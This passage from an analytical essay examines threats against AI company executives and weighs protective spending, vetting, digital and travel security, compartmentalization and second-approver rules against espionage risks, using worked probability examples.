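Meta spends far more on Mark Zuckerberg's security. In 2025 it spent about $8.5 million on direct security costs and gave him a $14 million allowance to further protect himself and his family. Including private aircraft, the total was $25.1 million. Hostility to AI can't explain most of this spending, because Fortune (2023) reported that Meta had already spent more than $26.8 million in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

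Other companies report spending much less. In 2024 Alphabet spent $6.8 million on security for Sundar Pichai, Apple spent $1.4 million on Tim Cook's and Tesla spent $500,000 on Elon Musk's, according to Fortune (2025). These figures are a poor guide to how well each person is protected, since Musk, for example, also has his own security company. Nearly 40 percent of leading technology companies disclosed spending on executives' security in 2025, up from about 27 percent four years earlier, according to Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026).

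### The sevenfold rise in threats

Liferaft, a company that monitors the web for corporate security teams, reported that online threats rose sevenfold between late February and May 2026. This is the most widely repeated figure about threats. It includes threats against data centers as well as AI executives, though news stories often mention only the executives.

Liferaft's software searches mainstream and less common social media for a client's chosen terms and sends alerts about what it finds, according to Security Executive Council's *Identifying and Authenticating Online Threats at the Speed of The Internet* (2025). In a report published on July 31, Liferaft analyzed thousands of social media and forum posts about anger at AI executives, opposition to new data centers and their use of resources, according to Boguslaw (2026). The sevenfold figure appeared earlier that month but probably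 came from the same monitoring.

The sevenfold figure means little without the starting count, since it could describe a rise from 20 posts to 140 or from 2,000 to 14,000. It also depends heavily on what Liferaft counts as a threat. Boguslaw criticizes Liferaft and similar firms for treating widespread dissent as a security problem. Liferaft also belongs to Securitas, the world's second-largest security company, which has an interest in selling more guards.

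The period also includes an attack on the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, found online sympathy for the attacker, including a suggestion that such attacks should happen nightly. Some of the rise may therefore be a reaction to that attack and might fade, though it could still do harm.

Independent monitoring gives a less alarming picture. *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), by the Soufan Center, a security research center, covers posts about data centers, mostly on X and Reddit, from July 2025 to July 2026. The center found that the number of posts surged from April, but only hundreds of posts and comments in the whole year contained threatening language. Most direct threats of violence concerned infrastructure, and only a small minority concerned individuals. However, the data wouldn't include someone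 who hates Altman for reasons unrelated to data centers. The center had also warned in May, in *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), that the most extreme anti-AI rhetoric had led to the targeting of individuals.

People who work in security think the danger has grown. The Next Web's *Why rising threats against tech executives may signal a deeper crisis* (2026) cites a Reuters report on a survey in which 42 percent of security chiefs, and 66 percent of those at American technology companies, said they had seen a significant increase in threats of violence against executives over two years. Security chiefs may overstate the increase because their budgets depend partly on such threats, but they also read the threatening messages themselves.

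Several incidents suggest that a board would be taking a foolish risk if it waited for better statistics before hiring guards. According to Lin, prosecutors say the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home was carrying an anti-AI text that called for the deaths of the industry's executives and investors and gave names and addresses. He denies the charges. Days later a man followed an employee into the lobby of Anthropic's San Francisco office after the employee swiped a badge, and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed". In August a Claude user claimed to have bought a rifle and to have Amodei in his sights, though he later said he was joking.

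### Violence or espionage?

Nearly everything Anthropic and Meta are known to buy with this money protects leaders from violence. A bodyguard can stop a man with a bottle of gasoline but can't see a fake login page on a leader's screen. Threat assessment has a similar limit. Analysts can often find angry people because they express their anger in public, but an intelligence officer who wants to befriend a finance chief won't reveal that aim publicly.

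Anthropic also seems to worry about spying. In its filing, it mentions "attempts to obtain confidential information through physical or digital means", but not who made them or whether they involved leaders. The company may protect the Amodeis' phones and accounts through its ordinary security department, whose costs wouldn't normally count as part of their pay. So while the disclosed bills are good evidence about the fear of violence, we can learn almost nothing from them about how well these leaders are protected from spies.

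Guards help against some spying. They could help stop a spy with a microphone from entering the building with the trick that got a stranger into Anthropic's lobby, and guards at a leader's house make it harder to steal her laptop. Guards would have been much less useful against the alleged bugging at OpenAI, because the accused man was an employee.

Protection can also create new ways to spy on a leader. A driver hears her phone calls, a guard knows whom she meets and when, and an internet-connected camera in her hallway may let a hacker watch her visitors. The company should vet drivers and guards and keep the cameras' software up to date. It could also ask guards to report strangers who keep turning up, though a leader may object to guards who report on her friends.

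### Three programs and four routes

The table rates the programs against four ways a foreign service might exploit a leader. It lists digital executive protection separately because it works differently from the rest of executive protection. The ratings are judgments based on how each measure works, since nobody has tested the programs against each other.

| Program | Witting recruitment | Phishing | Phone compromise | Exposure abroad |
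|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel vetting | Some effect: may find debts, hidden stakes and foreign ties | Almost none | Almost none | Little: contact reports may reveal an approach |
| Guards, secure homes and cars | Little: guards may notice an odd companion | None | Little: they deter theft of the phone | Some: they watch devices and visitors |
| Protection of accounts and devices | Little | Strong, if it includes security keys and safe account recovery | Moderate to strong | Some: encrypted apps and hardened phones |
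| Travel security | Some: contact reports may reveal cultivation | Little | Some: loaned phones hold less | Moderate: fewer secrets go on the trip |

Vetting acts mainly on witting recruitment because only that route requires the leader to betray the company. An honest chief executive can still type her password into a phishing page. Digital protection does little about witting recruitment because a leader who means to pass on the board's plans can log in with her own security key and read them.

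The four routes don't include a leader saying too much at a dinner in her own city. This omission is important because RAND's experts worried so much about casual disclosure. Neither vetting nor digital protection prevents it. If she remembers a travel briefing, it may also make her more careful at home.

### A worked example

Nobody knows how often any of these things happens to AI company leaders, so the following chances are assumptions. Suppose that in a given year a leader has a 0.5 percent chance of becoming a witting agent, a 5 percent chance of falling for a phishing attack, a 3 percent chance of having a compromised phone and a 2 percent chance of exposing secrets abroad. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one compromise is

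1 − (0.995 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98) ≈ 0.101,

or 10.1 percent.

Now suppose the company vets her, and that this halves the chance of witting recruitment. The chance of at least one compromise becomes

1 − (0.9975 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98) ≈ 0.099,

or 9.9 percent. If the company instead adopts digital and travel measures that cut each of the other three chances by 80 percent, it becomes

1 − (0.995 × 0.99 × 0.994 × 0.996) ≈ 0.025,

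or 2.5 percent.

This compares vetting alone with digital and travel measures combined. Digital measures alone would lower the figure to 4.0 percent and travel measures alone to 8.7 percent, so each still lowers it more than vetting does. Doing everything would lower it to 2.2 percent.

The result follows almost entirely from the assumption that witting recruitment is rare, because a program that halves a small chance can't reduce the total much. But the total gives equal weight to all compromises, and some are clearly worse than others.

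### How much worse a witting leader would have to be

Imagine a thousand leaders with these chances. In a year, vetting would prevent 2.5 of the five expected witting recruitments. The digital and travel measures would prevent 80 of the hundred expected compromises of other kinds. Vetting therefore prevents more expected harm only if one witting leader does more than

80 ÷ 2.5 = 32

times as much harm as one of the other compromises.

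A leader who knowingly helps a foreign service might well do that. Peter Williams, the defense-contractor executive, stole and sold hacking tools over three years. If a typical phone infection lasts a month, a leader who helps for three years is useful for 36 times as long. Unlike spyware, she can also explain which documents matter, answer follow-up questions and use her authority. Williams oversaw an inquiry into his own leak, and his company fired somebody else.

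But a hacker who gets into a mailbox for an hour may copy five years of email. In the earlier data center example, a leaked price limit cost the company about $123 million a year, and a hacker could learn that limit from one phished account. Thirty-two times that loss would be $3.9 billion a year. A chief executive who worked for a foreign intelligence service for several years might do harm on that scale, particularly if she helped it obtain the company's best models, but an outside director with one vote and six meetings a year probably couldn't.

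The damage argument therefore supports strict vetting much more strongly for the few people with the most authority than for every leader.

### Changing the assumptions

The break-even figure of 32 looks more precise than it is. Reasonable changes to the assumptions move it a long way.

| Change | How many times worse a witting leader must be before vetting prevents more harm |
|---|---|
| None | 32 |
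| Witting recruitment has a 2% chance, not 0.5% | 8 |
| Witting recruitment has a 0.1% chance | 160 |
| Vetting cuts witting recruitment by a tenth, not half | 160 |
| Digital and travel measures cut the other chances by 40%, not 80% | 16 |
| The other three chances are a tenth as high | 3.2 |
| Recruitment at 2%, the other chances a tenth as high, and measures that cut them by 40% | 0.4 |

In the last row, vetting prevents more harm even if a leader who knowingly cooperates with spies does no more damage than a hacked phone. Someone could reasonably make similar assumptions if they think AI leaders are prime targets for recruitment and already have fairly secure accounts.

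The least certain number is probably the chance of witting recruitment. No public case exists at a frontier AI company. The known rate among Americans with security clearances is below one in a million a year, so the example's 0.5 percent is more than 5,000 times as high. This suggests that the example overstates the benefit of vetting, although the comparison isn't a fair one, because spies often go undetected, cleared people have already passed vetting, and foreign services have more reason to pursue an AI company's chief executive than a typical cleared clerk.

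The effect of vetting is almost as uncertain, because the spies it deters are very hard to count. The effect of travel measures is also largely a guess. The best-supported assumption is that security keys stop most attempts to steal logins, though attackers can still use malware or talk a help desk into resetting an account.

The phishing and phone figures could easily be too high. A company with ten such leaders would have a 66 percent chance of at least one compromise every year. It is hard to tell whether that is realistic, because many compromises would go unnoticed.

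The routes aren't independent either. An intelligence service that fails to hack a leader may try to recruit her instead. Suppose digital and travel measures work as assumed but double the chance of witting recruitment from 0.5 to 1 percent. The chance of at least one compromise would still be only about 3 percent. However, five more leaders in every thousand would become witting agents, and if each did more than 16 times the harm of another kind of compromise, the measures would do more harm than good. Vetting would also be worth twice as much. This displacement is speculative, but a good reason to keep some vetting even at a company that prefers technical measures.

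Finally, suppose a leader also has a 10 percent chance each year of unwittingly revealing something important at home. The total risk starts at 19.1 percent. Vetting lowers it to 18.9 percent, and the digital and travel measures lower it to 12.2 percent, most of which comes from conversation.

### What RAND's experts disagreed about

The experts whom RAND consulted make a strong case for personnel security in general and a weaker one for putting leaders first, so the example contradicts them less than it may seem to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that these experts overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human intelligence are primary risks, and that companies should invest heavily in personnel security. But the experts were considering everyone who knows an algorithmic insight, and a company with 3,000 such employees is much more likely to have at least one witting agent among them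 than among its ten leaders. They also meant more than background checks, since personnel security includes monitoring behavior and handling departures.

The experts agreed much less about physical security. Some of the cybersecurity specialists doubted the value of soundproofing and shielding, while most of those from the intelligence community wanted both. Shielding blocks the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off, which an attacker may be able to decode.

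Each group may be judging by the attacks it has seen. Cybersecurity specialists spend their careers on network break-ins, while former intelligence officers may know of hidden microphones that were never made public, and may also be used to a government's budget. A company doesn't need to settle the whole dispute to protect its leaders. One soundproof room without phones is fairly cheap and protects the conversations that matter most, while a shielded building makes sense only for a company that expects an exceptionally capable attacker. Someone still has to search the soundproof room, because soundproofing doesn't stop a recorder inside.

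The other dispute was over whether a particular company's secrets justified measures that slow down work. More evidence about attacks would only partly settle it, because a company also has to decide how much its secrets are worth.

A leader's time is likely to be the largest cost. Dario Amodei's total reported pay for 2025 was $17.96 million, mostly in stock and options. If he worked 3,000 hours, that is about $6,000 an hour. A set of security measures that took up 15 minutes of his day on 250 days would cost

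250 × 0.25 × $6,000 = $375,000

a year. A security key costs tens of dollars. By this rough measure, a company should worry less about the price of equipment than about how often it interrupts the person who uses it.

A company that can spend $2.75 million guarding one person can also afford both vetting and digital protection. It would be a mistake to take the money from the guards, since a murder is a far worse loss than a leaked price. The company may still have to choose which to introduce first, because the leader's patience is limited. If she will accept only one new demand this year, a security key is probably a better choice than a long questionnaire about her finances. The order might be different for a new chief executive, because the board can make vetting a condition of the job.

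### Giving leaders less to reveal

All of these programs try to stop a foreign service from reaching what a leader knows. A company can also limit what she knows, which works against every route, including the dinner at home, because the service can't get information from her that she never had.

RAND's framework applies this idea to technical secrets. At level 2, a company shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At level 3, it divides the research into named compartments, each with its own access list and confidentiality agreement. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this rule particularly challenging for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The rule is at least as hard for a research chief to work under, because he or she has to decide which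 of those areas gets more computing power.

A company could apply the milder versions to leaders' other secrets. The finance chief needs to know that a new training method will save $200 million, but not how it works. A director can approve a spending limit for the negotiators without learning which concessions they plan to make first. The board can learn that the company has 14 serious unfixed weaknesses, and how long each will take to fix, without learning where they are.

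Suppose measures like these reduce the harm from every compromise by 30 percent. Count one ordinary compromise as one unit of harm and a witting leader as 32. A thousand leaders would then suffer

(5 × 32) + (100 × 1) = 260

units of expected harm in a year. Vetting prevents 80 of them, the digital and travel measures prevent 80, and reducing what leaders know prevents 78. The 30 percent is a guess, but the example shows that a modest reduction in what each leader knows could be worth as much as either of the other options.

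Withholding information from leaders leads to worse decisions. A finance chief who doesn't understand the training method can't tell whether the promised saving is realistic. Directors have a duty to inform themselves before they vote, and a board that gets only summaries has to trust whoever writes them. That person has a lot of power and becomes a better target. Secrecy can also hide bad news from the people responsible for acting on it. If a new model has a dangerous capability, the chief executive and the board need to know enough about it to delay the release.

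It therefore makes sense to withhold details that can't affect a leader's decision, and to let her request more when she thinks they could matter. The company can record those requests and limit how long she keeps the material. RAND suggests this kind of temporary access for technical systems at level 3. A leader who asks for everything every week defeats the arrangement, but the record lets someone raise the problem with her.

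At level 4 RAND also suggests canary traps, a form of deliberate misinformation. In a common version, each person gets a slightly different copy of a document, so the company can trace a leaked copy to its recipient. For board papers the company should vary the wording and not the figures, because directors can't do their job with false numbers. The trap helps only after a leak, and it doesn't show whether a director sold her copy or somebody hacked her tablet.

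### Requiring a second approver

A second approver limits what a leader can do rather than what she can reveal. A company could extend RAND's two-person rule for sensitive secrets to decisions such as relaxing a security rule, postponing a major security project or choosing who investigates a leak. If each of two leaders has a 0.5 percent chance of being a witting agent, and the chances are independent, the chance that both are is

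0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025,

or one in 40,000. An attacker who has taken over one leader's account would also have to deceive or compromise the second.

The calculation assumes that the second approver dares to refuse, so the second approver for the chief executive's own requests should be a board member or someone else she can't fire. Because she could also keep a security project off the board's agenda, the security chief should be able to add items to the agenda himself.

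This measure conflicts with the previous one because a second approver has to understand the decision. If two people must agree before negotiators raise their offer, both have to know the limit, and a foreign intelligence service can target either of them. One well-protected person may therefore be safer than two for keeping the limit secret. A second approver is worth the extra exposure for security exceptions, because the details of an exception are usually less valuable than the power to grant it.

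The extra work is manageable for a short list of decisions. If a company grants 400 security exceptions a year and each takes a second person 20 minutes, the total is about 133 hours. Delay is a bigger problem. A day's wait hardly matters when an executive wants to use her own tablet, but it could matter a great deal during an outage or an attack, when an outside engineer may need access at three in the morning. RAND's level 5 bans exceptions despite this drawback.

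A less strict company could let one leader act alone in an emergency, with an approval that expires after 24 hours unless a second person confirms it. Attackers would then have a reason to invent emergencies, so the system should notify the second person immediately. It should also record who claimed each emergency and why, so that the board can question an executive who claims them repeatedly.
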